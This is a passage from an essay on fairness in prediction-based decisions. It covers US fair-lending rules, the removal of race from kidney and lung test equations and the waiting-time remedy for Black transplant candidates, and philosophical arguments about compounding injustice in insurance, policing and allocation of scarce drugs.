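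These findings rest on assumptions about how people respond to loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* explains that researchers usually make such assumptions because historical data can't show how a population would have changed under a different lending rule. The evidence is therefore weaker than that on university admissions, where Bleemer could follow real applicants after California banned preferences.

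### Whether US law allows separate cut-offs

When groups' scores differ, a bank normally needs a lower cut-off for one group to reach parity. American lenders generally may not do this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows credit-scoring systems to use age as long as it doesn't count against older people, but they may not use any other protected characteristic.

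The main exception is for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise not get credit. A for-profit lender could previously reserve such a program for a particular racial group or for women if it had a written plan and those people would probably have been refused credit or offered worse terms. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. This ban doesn't apply to programs run by non-profit organisations or authorised by a government. For-profit lenders that use another protected characteristic, such as religion, must have evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of it.

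The CFPB also declared that the act doesn't cover disparate impact. In the agency's view, a lender whose neutral criteria disadvantage one group no longer violates the act unless it chose those criteria as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose programs (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already ended their programs (Place 2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*).

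The rule faces at least two lawsuits. NCLC describes one in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to strike it down. The National Urban League and an association of community developers, both represented by NCLC, filed another in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer also says that as of 2023, lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. If those lenders were refusing people who would have repaid, more loans would help the applicants, and the harm in the delayed-impact model would be less likely.

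A bank can still lower its cut-off for everyone. The CFPB's commentary suggests, for example, new products for people whose only problem is a short credit history. In the example with groups a and b, a single cut-off at a repayment chance of 0.7 would increase the number of loans to group b from 20 to 40, the number that raises its average score the most, and leave group a's at 80. Group b's acceptance rate would still be half of group a's.

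## Kidney and lung tests: correcting the measurement instead of the acceptance rate

A bank that lowers its cut-off changes who gets a loan but leaves the credit scores as they are. Where measurement bias has distorted the records, an institution can correct them instead. American medicine has tried this with common kidney and lung tests, both of which used to include an adjustment for race that made Black patients look healthier.

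### How race entered the kidney test

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate, which measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 usually counts as chronic kidney disease. To measure the rate directly, a clinic has to put a chemical into the patient's blood and track how quickly the chemical leaves in the urine. Laboratories therefore estimate the rate from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. More creatinine generally means that the kidneys are filtering badly.

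In the 1990s, according to Harvard Medical School, researchers noticed that Black people had faster kidney filtration rates than white people of the same age, sex and creatinine level. To avoid diagnosing too many Black people with kidney disease, they added a race coefficient, a number by which laboratories multiplied a Black patient's estimated filtration rate. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the coefficient raised the estimate by 21.2% in the first widely used equation and by 15.9% in its successor. The first equation came from a study of 1,628 patients, about 12% of them Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that the study's staff decided who was Black without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

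The coefficient mattered most to people who needed a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to collect waiting time when their estimate falls to 20. Suppose a Black woman and a white woman have the same age and creatinine level, and the white woman's estimate is exactly 20. With the 15.9% coefficient, the Black woman's estimate is 23.2, and her waiting time doesn't start until her estimate without the coefficient falls to about 17.3. If that estimate falls by two points a year, this takes another 16 months.

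Patients move up the transplant list as they accumulate waiting time, a transplant surgeon told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The wait averages three to five years and can be far longer in some parts of the country.

### The 2021 equation

The simplest correction is to delete the race coefficient, and some hospitals did. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) tested three equations: the old one, the old one without the coefficient, and a new one fitted without race. They compared each with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people, 579 of whom were Black.

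| Creatinine equation | Median error for Black participants | Median error for others |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation with the coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation did overestimate Black patients' kidney function in these data, which supports the charge of measurement bias. But the new one underestimates it by about as much, and the difference between the two groups' errors grows from 3.2 points to 7.6. The old equation showed no average bias for either group in the data researchers used to build it.

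A clinic that relies on creatinine alone therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. If a patient is approaching a transplant, an estimate that is too high makes her lose waiting time, while one that is too low puts her on the list early. The figures are also weak evidence about such patients, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured rate below 30.

In September 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation to every American laboratory. *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) also recommends that doctors more often confirm the result with a second blood marker, cystatin C. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both markers came within 30% of the measured rate for more than 90% of people in each group, and that errors differed less between groups than with either marker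 alone.

Later studies support this. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled earlier tests, found the same average error of 1.8 points for Black and other participants when the equations used both markers, though the figure for Black participants was much less certain. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, but found no such difference for equations that included cystatin C. The most accurate correction is therefore to add a cystatin C test, which many laboratories do not yet run quickly or cheaply.

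### Giving back the waiting time

On July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned equations that include race. The ban ended the delay for new patients but did not help Black patients already on the list. The network's board unanimously approved a remedy for them that December, and it took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

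Under the rule, a transplant programme searches each Black candidate's old laboratory results for a test on which the candidate scored above 20 with the race coefficient but would have scored 20 or below without it. The network then counts the candidate's waiting time from the date of that test. According to SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, programmes had until January 3, 2024, to notify everyone on their lists and submit the corrections.

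A team led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi studied the results in the records of 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 Black candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. The credits totalled about 51,000 years, an average of 2.4 years each, so some people gained much more than the median. By the end of the study, 7,484 of those credited had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off. Rates for other candidates didn't change significantly, and white patients still had the highest rate.

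Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed patients of other races. That is probably a little too strong. BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* reports that the gains came mainly from deceased donors. A kidney that goes to one candidate can't go to another. But other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one. Even if every extra transplant would otherwise have gone to them, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, which would be easy to miss while transplants overall were increasing.

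Candidates who moved down the list also have a weaker complaint than the ten people who lost sales jobs under parity. Those ten could sell better than the people who replaced them. A kidney candidate who moved down had been ahead of someone only because the old equation had delayed the start of that person's waiting time.

The credit also reaches the right individuals more reliably than equal hiring rates would, because each person gets back the waiting time she lost because of the coefficient. This precision depends on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of the 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received credit.

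| Outcome for eligible patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, which surprised Khazanchi. He suggests that some transplant centres lacked the staff to track down tests done years earlier, often at other hospitals. Other candidates may have had no earlier test because doctors didn't diagnose their kidney disease until their kidneys had failed. These patients may have suffered most from poor access to care, but the rule can't help them because it compensates only for wrong estimates, and they never received an estimate.

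ConsultantLive reported in 2026 that, after these gains, transplant rates had flattened and begun to decline again, and that getting onto the waiting list remained the main obstacle for disadvantaged patients. In Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, Khazanchi says that Black patients still don't receive transplants equitably, although doctors diagnose them with kidney failure at much higher rates.

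### When a lower kidney estimate is a disadvantage

A lower estimate helps the patient with the waiting list but may not help with other decisions. James Diao and Arjun Manrai of Harvard Medical School led two projections of the effects on Black adults across the country, first if laboratories simply deleted the coefficient and then if they adopted the 2021 equation. The figures for the second projection come from the abstract in Physician's Weekly.

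| Projected effect on Black adults | Coefficient deleted | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses of chronic kidney disease | Nearly 1 million | 434,000 |
| Moved to a more advanced stage | 1.2 million | 584,000 |
| No longer eligible to donate a kidney | Up to 560,000 | 246,000 |

In the first projection, up to 14,000 more Black patients would qualify for a transplant, but forty times as many Black people would become ineligible to donate a kidney. Living donors are often relatives of the patient, and *Eliminating Race From eGFR Calculations* (Bellini, Nozdrin and colleagues, 2022) describes a transplant from a living donor as the best treatment for kidney failure. The correction could therefore put a woman on the waiting list sooner but also stop her brother from donating to her.

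If the brother's lower estimate is right, the hospital has protected him from giving up a kidney he needs, but if it is wrong, the hospital has needlessly stopped him from helping his sister. Few people volunteer to donate, so hospitals can reasonably measure each volunteer's filtration rate directly instead of relying on any equation.

The kidney equation affects many more people through their prescriptions. Weak kidneys clear some drugs too slowly, so doctors reduce the dose or avoid the drug. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* estimates that under the 2021 equation, 222,000 Black adults may face such limits on drugs for conditions that include high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes and chronic pain. About 1.47 million other adults may no longer face them. A smaller dose prevents poisoning in patients whose kidneys are weak,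 but if their kidneys work better than estimated, it may worsen diabetes control or raise the risk of a stroke.

Manrai expects many doctors to keep patients on drugs they tolerate well and monitor them more closely. He is more worried about patients who later develop heart disease or diabetes, because a doctor who sees the lower estimate may hesitate to start treatment.

### What counts as normal for a pair of lungs

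A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, both in the first second and in total. The laboratory then compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The equations that most laboratories used after 2012 to calculate the expected value also took race into account. Healthy Black and Asian people in the reference studies had smaller lung volumes on average, so the equations set a lower expected value for them. A Black patient and a white patient of the same age, sex and height who breathed out the same amount could therefore get different diagnoses.

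This practice assumed that the differences were natural. *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* traces the assumption to a widespread belief in genetic differences between races, but notes that genetic research has since shown race to be a poor proxy for genetic variation. Polluted air in childhood can also leave people with smaller lungs. If this has happened more often in one group, members of that group who seem healthy already have some of the damage, and a normal value based on them treats that damage as healthy and makes further damage harder to detect.

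New lung-function equations in 2022 dropped race, and the American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended them in April 2023. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied the old and new equations to the tests of 8,431 Black and white people. The table shows how many had results suggesting restriction, meaning that their lungs hold too little air.

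| Reference values | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Race-specific | 26.8% | 22.6% |
| Race-neutral | 37.5% | 18.0% |

The old values came much closer to statistical parity. Doctors often count a lung volume as abnormal if it falls below that of 95% of healthy people, and the race-specific equations set that cutoff separately for each group. In effect, they ranked patients within their race, as the Employment Service ranked job applicants. This method helped Black applicants get referrals but made it harder for Black patients to get a diagnosis.

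The evidence on accuracy mostly favours dropping race, though not overwhelmingly. A 2024 study compared the two sets of lung equations in 369,077 people and found that they predicted breathing problems, hospital stays and deaths about equally well. That comparison measured how well each set ranks people by risk, so it doesn't show where to draw the line between healthy and ill. With the usual line, the race-neutral equations identified more of the Black participants who had or would develop health problems, but also wrongly flagged more who would not.

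*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function carries similar risks of death regardless of race. If so, two people with the same lung volumes should generally get the same reading.

### One lower reading, several decisions

The 2024 researchers also recalculated the positions of all 1,399 people on the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants. One was a 72-year-old Black woman who could breathe out 1.96 litres. That was 75% of normal under the race-specific equations but 65% under the race-neutral ones, which raised the normal value for her from about 2.6 litres to 3.0. She would have moved up from 1,308th place to 1,158th, shortening her expected wait by 4.6 weeks.

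The same fall from 75% to 65% has different consequences for other people. Suppose it happens to both volumes of a patient who has never had asthma.

| Decision | At 75% of normal | At 65% of normal | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung transplant list, 2020 rules | Lower priority | Higher priority | Better |
| Disability rating for a veteran | 10% | 30% | Better |
| Firefighting job | May qualify | Disqualified | Loses the job, but may avoid danger |
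| Surgery for lung cancer | Surgeon more likely to recommend it | Surgeon less likely to recommend it | Depends on the real risk |

The researchers projected that the race-neutral equations would raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans nationwide by about $1.1 billion, or 17%, and cut those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. About 754,000 Black adults would no longer qualify as firefighters, while 1.27 million white adults would newly qualify. Most of these adults don't plan to become firefighters, but some are among the million Americans who already are.

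Black people as a group would therefore gain money and lose access to a job because of a single change in a number. Looking only at that number, or at how many Black people fell below a threshold, would not show whether the change was good for them. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* warns that applying white reference values to everyone could class almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function. Some people without lung disease would then lose access to surgery or jobs. The race-neutral values that doctors have since adopted are less strict because they average across racial groups, but the warning still applies to people close to a threshold.

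### Lung cancer surgery

Removing part of a lung can cure cancer, and surgeons use spirometry to judge whether a patient could manage with the lung tissue that remains. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend an operation for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results instead of race-specific ones.

Some of those patients may lose their best chance of a cure, while others may avoid an operation that was more dangerous for them than their surgeon believed. As with the cancer drug, the decision should depend on each patient's own chance of doing well. Race-specific readings don't help surgeons judge that chance, because adding race doesn't improve predictions of complications after surgery.

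A more accurate reading can still lead to a bad decision if the cut-off is wrong. Suppose surgeons had learned from experience to operate on anyone at or above 60% of normal, and their Black patients with a reading of 60% on the old scale had done well. On the new scale the same patients might have a reading of 52%, and surgeons who kept the 60% cut-off would turn them away for no good reason. They should use the new reading and set a new cut-off based on how patients with each reading have fared. Hedden's distinction between a prediction and the decision based on it applies here. The reading can be the same for every purpose, while surgeons, fire departments and pension offices each set their own cut-offs.

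### Three remedies compared

The kidney and lung tests let us compare three responses to a biased record: correcting it, compensating people for its past effects, and equalising acceptance rates across groups in decisions that use it.

| Remedy | Kidney waiting list | Disability pay for lung damage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the record | New patients join when their kidneys are weak enough | Future payments match lung damage more closely |
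| Compensate for the past | Candidates get back the time they can prove they lost | Veterans and workers receive what the old readings cost them |
| Equalise rates | Each group gets transplants at the same rate, whatever its need | The same share of each group gets paid, whatever its damage |

Correcting a test helps only people whose cases are still open. Someone who spent an extra two years on dialysis, or whose disability pension was too small for twenty years, also needs compensation. The kidney rule compensates patients for lost waiting time. Khazanchi and three co-authors have called for a remedy for people whose disability ratings or workers' compensation the old lung equations may have reduced, according to Mass General Brigham. A pension office could do this more easily than a transplant network, because it can recalculate old spirometry results and because money, unlike kidneys,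 is not in fixed supply.

Equal rates can be calculated over different populations, and the choice matters a great deal. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. Suppose groups a and b each have 100,000 members, and 100 people in group a and 300 in group b have kidney failure. There are 200 kidneys available. Because of poor access to doctors, only 150 of group b's patients are on the waiting list, compared with 90 of group a's.

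| Equal rates among | Kidneys for group b | Kidneys for group a | Patients in b who get one | Patients in a who get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 33% | 100% |
| People on the waiting list | 125 | 75 | 42% | 75% |
| People with kidney failure | 150 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

Parity across everyone gives group b the fewest kidneys. Parity among people on the list gives it more, and wouldn't harm the recipients, since almost everyone on the list is better off with a kidney. But it still leaves out the 150 people in group b who never reached the list, whom injustice may have harmed most. The policy in the third row treats people with equal needs equally only because it takes their illness into account.

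Parity among listed patients would also be less precise than backdating. It would help a Black candidate whom the coefficient never delayed, and could delay a transplant for a white candidate who had waited longer. But it doesn't require old laboratory records. Where those are missing, as they were for 104 of the 274 eligible patients at the single hospital, a transplant network might reasonably give a standard credit based on the typical delay. The credit would still compensate for an identified error, and the network could stop giving it once the affected patients had left the list.

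For lungs, equalising rates would largely bring back the old reference values. The injustice rule requires paying the same share of each group, which would underpay Black veterans if they have more lung damage because of where they lived and worked.

### Whether race belongs in the prediction

The case for keeping race in the kidney equation rests on accuracy. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment for Black and other patients whose directly measured kidney function was the same. If a Black patient and a white patient both have a true rate of 60, the median errors that Inker and colleagues found for the 2021 creatinine equation would put their estimates at about 56 and 64, so a doctor would diagnose kidney disease in the Black patient but not the white patient. With the old equation, which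 included race, their estimates would be closer, at about 64 and 60.5.

Williams also cites a projection that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults, who are outside the group the change was meant to help. Some of them will have been misdiagnosed, but others may miss early treatment or take drugs their kidneys can't handle.

One reply is that race is a crude and unstable category. The coefficient raised every Black patient's result by the same percentage, including patients with one white parent. It may not hold outside the American studies that produced it. In the English study, removing it didn't significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference in creatinine, either. Manrai says the evidence doesn't support the explanation many doctors learned, that Black people have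 more muscle.

Another reply is that race stands in for social conditions. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* suggests that in many Black people, lower lung function may reflect harmful exposures, such as those early in life, rather than lung disease. This is a powerful objection to adjusting lung tests for race, because the tests are meant to find damage and the adjustment can hide damage that those conditions caused. The adjustment also doesn't make predictions more accurate, so nothing is lost by dropping it.

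The objection is weaker for kidney tests. A proxy for social conditions can still improve a prediction, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues advised that a care programme's software may do better if it uses patients' race. Dropping the race coefficient means accepting a larger difference between the groups' errors or finding another way to reduce it. Accepting the difference is reasonable for the transplant list, where the old error delayed treatment for a group that already had worse access to it. It is harder to defend for drug doses, where an error in either direction can harm the patient.

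Cystatin C removes most of the conflict because it improves accuracy without using race. This second test matters most for patients near a threshold. A Black patient with a creatinine estimate of 57 may not have kidney disease, and a white patient with an estimate of 22 may already qualify for the transplant list. A doctor who orders cystatin C for both can find out before changing a prescription or before a patient loses months of waiting time.

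## Police patrols and scarce drugs: predictions that hold only because of injustice

A second blood test can correct a doctor's estimate of how well a patient's kidneys work, but a better measurement wouldn't help a woman who is beaten by her husband and wants to buy life insurance. She really is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge her more. Leaving him doesn't lower the price, because women who leave are especially at risk of being killed.

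The American Prospect cites a 1994 Judiciary Committee report which found that eight of 16 large insurers considered past medical claims related to domestic violence when deciding whom to insure and how much to charge.

### Making an earlier wrong worse

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, calls the woman Amy and argues that the insurer compounds the injustice she has suffered. In Hellman's account, a decision compounds an injustice if it meets two conditions:

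1. The decision-maker takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for the decision.
2. The decision deepens or prolongs the harm that the injustice did to the victim.

Hellman argues that Amy's past should constrain the insurer, even though the insurer did not abuse her, because it chooses its prices and that choice determines whether the abuse also costs her money. This reason not to charge her more is separate from any duty to compensate her, which falls on her husband, and from the general duty to work for a more just society. Hellman's argument starts from what the decision-maker does to a victim, unlike the argument about hiring, which started from what applicants are not responsible for.

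The insurer uses the abuse itself against Amy, but Hellman's principle also covers decisions based on an injustice's effects. In another of her examples, Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer rejects her because she lacks the skills it wants. The employer has nothing against people from bad schools, but Hellman still thinks the rejection compounds the injustice, since Aliyah's poor skills are the immediate effect of the underfunding and the employer decides which skills to require and how much they count.

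Other reasons can outweigh the reason to avoid adding to a past injustice. A woman whose partner is abusive because he was abused himself may leave him, even though leaving adds to the harm he suffered. In hiring and lending, Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall just short of the bar. She thinks it is strong enough to stop the insurer from charging Amy more, but an insurer that kept Amy's price down while its rivals did not would have to raise everyone else's prices a little and could lose customers. A law that binds all insurers solves that problem. According to a 2015 article Hellman cites, 42 states had laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

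### Caution with a feature or equal rates

Hellman's principle gives the insurer a reason not to hold a particular fact against a particular person, but it doesn't lead to statistical parity. If the insurer ignores abuse, Amy pays the same as a similar woman who wasn't abused, but the insurer may still accept two racial groups at different rates because they differ in age or smoking. At the sales firm, an applicant from group b whose parents paid for her internship would gain from equal hiring rates but not from the principle.

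Unlike the injustice rule, the principle also depends on whether a decision harms the victim. In the pollution case, the clinic treats more mothers in group b because of how injustice affected them, but the treatment benefits their children, so it doesn't compound the injustice. A bank that refuses a loan its applicant couldn't repay may not make her worse off either.

One advantage of parity is that a lender doesn't have to find every predictor that injustice has affected. In another of Hellman's examples, employers have discriminated against Darnell because he is Black, so his salary is low. A lender stops using income and has a program search for other predictors of repayment. The program picks credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination has probably damaged all three, since low pay and stress affect people's debts, bodies and marriage prospects. A lender that removes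 unjust features one at a time may never remove them all. Equal acceptance rates would make this unnecessary, but would mean lending to some people who will default. Hellman prefers to direct the program to look for predictors that are accurate and also reduce the gap between groups.

### Whether compounding is a separate wrong

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that something about the insurer is troubling, but thinks two other concerns explain it.

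One concern is that the insurer makes life worse for Amy, who is already badly off through no fault of her own. That would be equally true if she had been born with a heart defect. Hellman is open to extending her principle to bad luck, but says she is more confident that it applies to injustice.

The other is that a company that profits from a wrong appears comfortable with it. Eidelson's evidence is the case of a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice, but who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is true only because of racism. The decision seems objectionable for the same reason as the insurer's, even though it makes nobody's earlier injury worse.

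Eidelson then describes a decision that doesn't particularly raise either concern. Suppose a state is choosing which prisoners to release early, and childhood abuse predicts reoffending. Using the abuse itself as a predictor is disturbing. But suppose the state instead uses a personality test that measures how prone people are to violence, and one prisoner scores worse because he was abused. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

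In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues that a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains the examples better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice.

According to Eidelson, Hellman replied that the two of them may simply have different intuitions. They agree about Amy but disagree about two people who are equally badly off, one because of a crime and the other because of an illness. Hellman thinks the insurer has an additional reason not to charge the crime victim more, and Eidelson doesn't. The sick person would find Hellman's view hard to accept, since the higher price hurts her just as much.

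Eidelson would instead justify restricting selection by merit on the basis of its effects on society. When wealth and jobs track race, employers come to rely on stereotypes, people respond by investing less in skills that employers won't recognise, and disadvantage concentrates in the same neighbourhoods and families. He thinks the case for breaking up such a pattern would be no weaker if it had come about innocently, whereas the injustice rule requires that it came from injustice. He also accepts that the case can fail. If relaxed mortgage criteria left many new borrowers bankrupt, for example, a bank might do better to keep the old criteria.

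### Crime records and cameras

Eidelson accepts the personality test because it would work equally well without the injustice. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) turn that reasoning into a general criterion. Loi also co-wrote the paper by Hertweck and colleagues that examined the injustice rule.

They compare two ways of deciding where to send police. One program uses records of past crimes to predict where the next will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, the program searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and sends officers to the area.

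Both programs will often send police to the same places. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods in the United States as in white ones. Under either program, innocent people in those neighbourhoods face more needless stops and searches and a greater risk that police will injure or kill them, yet the first program seems less fair.

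Existing theories have trouble explaining why. The crime records might lead to more mistakes, but the first program would still seem worse if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on them, so that both programs were wrong equally often. Hellman's principle condemns both programs, because injustice helped cause the crime each responds to. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that relying on algorithms against a background of structural injustice is procedurally unjust, which also applies to both. Prediction itself is not the problem either, since few people object to extra officers at a large event.

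Loi and colleagues think the difference lies in why the evidence is informative. Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence a guide to the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of an injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a society close to ours without that injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still predict the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If it wouldn't, it fails.

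They trace the patterns in crime records back to redlining, the practice of marking minority neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. Redlining led to segregation, then to underfunded schools, few jobs, concentrated poverty and more crime. Without the first steps, they argue, crime would be spread more evenly, and its past locations would do little to predict its future ones. A camera, by contrast, would record whoever is in front of it in any society.

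| Evidence | Why it is informative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence in a segregated district | Poverty caused by segregation | Fails |
| Past thefts at a busy station | Crowds and distraction | Passes |
| Several break-ins on one block within days | A short-term pattern in offenders' behaviour | Passes |
| Camera footage of a crime | The offender was there | Passes |
| A defendant's address or lack of a job | Unequal housing and work | Fails |
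| Threats made during the crime | The defendant's own conduct | Passes |

A police force may still use evidence that is predictive only because of injustice, but it should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens such as patrols or detention. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes a similar distinction for trials. It argues that a court that relies on racially unbiased evidence of what happened is fair to Black defendants, even if racist disinvestment contributed to the crime and society is unfair to them.

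The test allows some things that other theories forbid. Loi and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts reoffending from stress hormones and heart rate, and think many people would find it less troubling than one that uses income and postcode. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen would reject both tools as evidence of law-breaking. She thinks people are entitled to know which variables will count against them and to be able to avoid them, and people don't choose their hormone levels.

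The test is also more permissive than Hellman's principle about Amy. A history of abuse predicts her death largely because her husband may attack her again, so using it to set her price fails the test. But if he has already damaged her kidneys, the insurer could charge her more for that without failing the test, because weak kidneys shorten life in any society. She would still be paying more because of the same crime. Anyone who thinks she shouldn't pay more in the first case will probably think the same in the second, and the test can't account for that second judgment.

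### Three patients and one scarce drug

Loi and colleagues also apply the test to medicine. A hospital has an expensive or scarce drug and uses a program to predict who will benefit. Suppose the drug helps 80% of patients in general but only 40% of each of three kinds of patient:

| Patient | Why the drug helps less often | Test | Chance of benefit with transport and housing support |
|---|---|---|---|
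| Has a genetic variant | Her body processes the drug differently | Passes | 40% |
| Has type 2 diabetes | The disease weakens the drug's effect | Passes | 40% |
| Has no stable home | She misses appointments and can't store the drug | Fails | 80% |

The genetic variant would reduce the drug's effect even in a just society, and Loi and colleagues consider it generally acceptable to allocate scarce treatment by such differences. They add that researchers still have a duty to develop drugs that work for people with the variant.

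Injustice is partly responsible for the second patient's diabetes, because people in marginalised communities have had less access to nutritious food, preventive care and clean surroundings. In a just society fewer of them would have the disease, but those who had it would respond to the drug as she does. As with a crime on camera, injustice made the fact, here her diabetes, more common but doesn't explain why it is informative. The remedy is to prevent diabetes, but it is too late to do that for her.

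The drug would work normally in the third patient's body if she could take it as prescribed. Unstable housing predicts failure only because nobody has removed the obstacles it creates, and a hospital can remove them by paying for transport, helping her find housing or assigning someone to coordinate her care. This support would not restore the benefit for the other patients, because their obstacles are in their bodies.

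Support can also be a good use of money. Suppose a course of the drug costs $10,000 and the support costs $1,000. For patients who lack stable homes, each successful treatment then costs $25,000 without the support and $13,750 with it, not much more than the $12,500 for patients in general.

Equal treatment rates would not distinguish between these patients. If diabetes and unstable housing are both more common in group b because of injustice, the injustice rule requires the hospital to treat the same share of each group. Patients without homes would get the drug, but the obstacles they face would remain. Moving ten courses from other patients to patients with diabetes would, on average, produce four successes instead of eight.

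Loi and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that ignoring differences in the chance of success would not help the most disadvantaged. The cancer drug's side effects made some patients worse off, but here a 40% chance of success is much better for the patient than none. The diabetic patient loses that chance when the hospital passes her over, and the hospital's justification is that the drug will do more good for someone else.

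The test also doesn't quite identify which obstacles support can fix. A patient who has chosen to live on a remote island may miss appointments just as often. Distance would make treatment harder even in a just society, so the prediction passes the test, but paying for her boat ticket would still restore the drug's benefit. The strongest reason to support a patient is that the support works, whether or not her obstacle is unjust.

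### When injustice is a reason to use the prediction

So far, failing the test has counted against using a prediction, but Loi and colleagues argue that it counts in favour when the decision helps people. Suppose a hospital uses historical data to choose patients for an intensive diabetes prevention programme, and the data show a higher risk in some minority communities, partly because of injustice. The evidence fails the test, but the hospital shouldn't discard it. Loi and colleagues think the unjust cause strengthens the case for using it.

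As with the kidney waiting list, choosing by risk departs from parity, because it gives the group with more disease more places than equal selection rates would.

A city could also use crime records to decide where to offer help, such as better street lighting, support for neighbourhood watch groups or mediation between residents. Yen and Hung similarly propose a social safety net to control discrimination in predictive policing.

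Evidence that passes the test can be used for either purpose. A high blood alcohol level can justify suspending a driver's licence or offering treatment, and Loi and colleagues don't think their principle favours one over the other.

The claim that an unjust cause strengthens the case for help is open to Eidelson's objection. Someone whose risk of diabetes is genetic needs prevention just as much as someone whose risk comes from injustice. Giving priority to the victim of injustice requires the further claim that society owes her compensation for what it did, and that doesn't follow from how the prediction works.

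### What would happen in a just society

The test requires a judgement about a society that nobody has observed. One objection is that injustice has shaped so much that imagining it away would change everything else too. Loi and colleagues reply that many mechanisms, such as a camera's optics or a drug's chemistry, plainly don't depend on injustice. They concede that other cases are uncertain, but think reasonable confidence is enough. In a just society, eyewitnesses would almost certainly still be useful, and postcodes would probably not predict who repays loans.

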